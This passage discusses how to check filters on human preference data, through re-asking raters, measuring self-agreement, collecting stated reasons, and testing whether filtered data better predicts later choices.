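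The effect could be much smaller for a utility model fitted to comparisons. If lenient raters simply give lower numbers to everything, they still rank the prompts in the same order as strict raters, and comparisons record only the order. The verdicts in PluriHarms, by contrast, depend on a fixed cut-off of 50, so they are sensitive to how people use the scale.

### Asking the same people again

Developers could check a filter by sending a sample of the comparisons it removed back to the original raters, without showing them their earlier answers. If raters give a wrong answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will reverse 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. So

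share reversed = 0.2 + 0.6 × share wrong

If raters repeat the removed comparisons and reverse 35% of the labels, only a quarter of the removed labels were wrong. A sample of 200 removed comparisons would estimate this share to within about 12 percentage points. The raters should also repeat some comparisons that the filter kept, to measure the ordinary error rate.

Judging individual raters this way is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But a rater who matches 16 of 20 earlier answers could have a true self-agreement rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so excluding people on this evidence would often be a mistake.

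Repeating a question cannot expose an error that raters make both times, so it also helps to know why they chose as they did. Their reasons are most useful when they include something missing from the data, as when people told Ryan and colleagues that they expected a more expensive test to be better. People can also invent reasons afterwards, as participants did in Wu's experiment, but this is less likely if they think aloud while choosing.

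### Predicting later choices

If an unusual answer reflects a real preference, it should help to predict what the same person chooses next. Li and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and having it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when the model saw the average ratings of all participants instead. So people differ from the average in ways that are partly stable, although part of this stability may be a habit of giving high or low numbers. Running the test separately on the strict and lenient halves would show whether the lenient raters' answers are less predictable.

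The same approach can test a filter. A developer would fit one model to all of a group's comparisons and another to the filtered ones, then see which better predicts the group's later choices. Those choices must be unfiltered and must include people whose earlier answers the filter removed. Otherwise the filter could appear to work only because it dropped the people who are hardest to predict. De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019), in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, suggest that numeracy, decision-making style and experience with a treatment are crucial to how predictable people's choices are, so the people dropped may well share some of these traits.

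Better predictions after removal would show that the removed judgements were poor evidence of what people choose, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. For example, a rater who always picks the longer recipe is easy to predict, but someone would have to cook from both recipes to find out whether those choices are mistakes.
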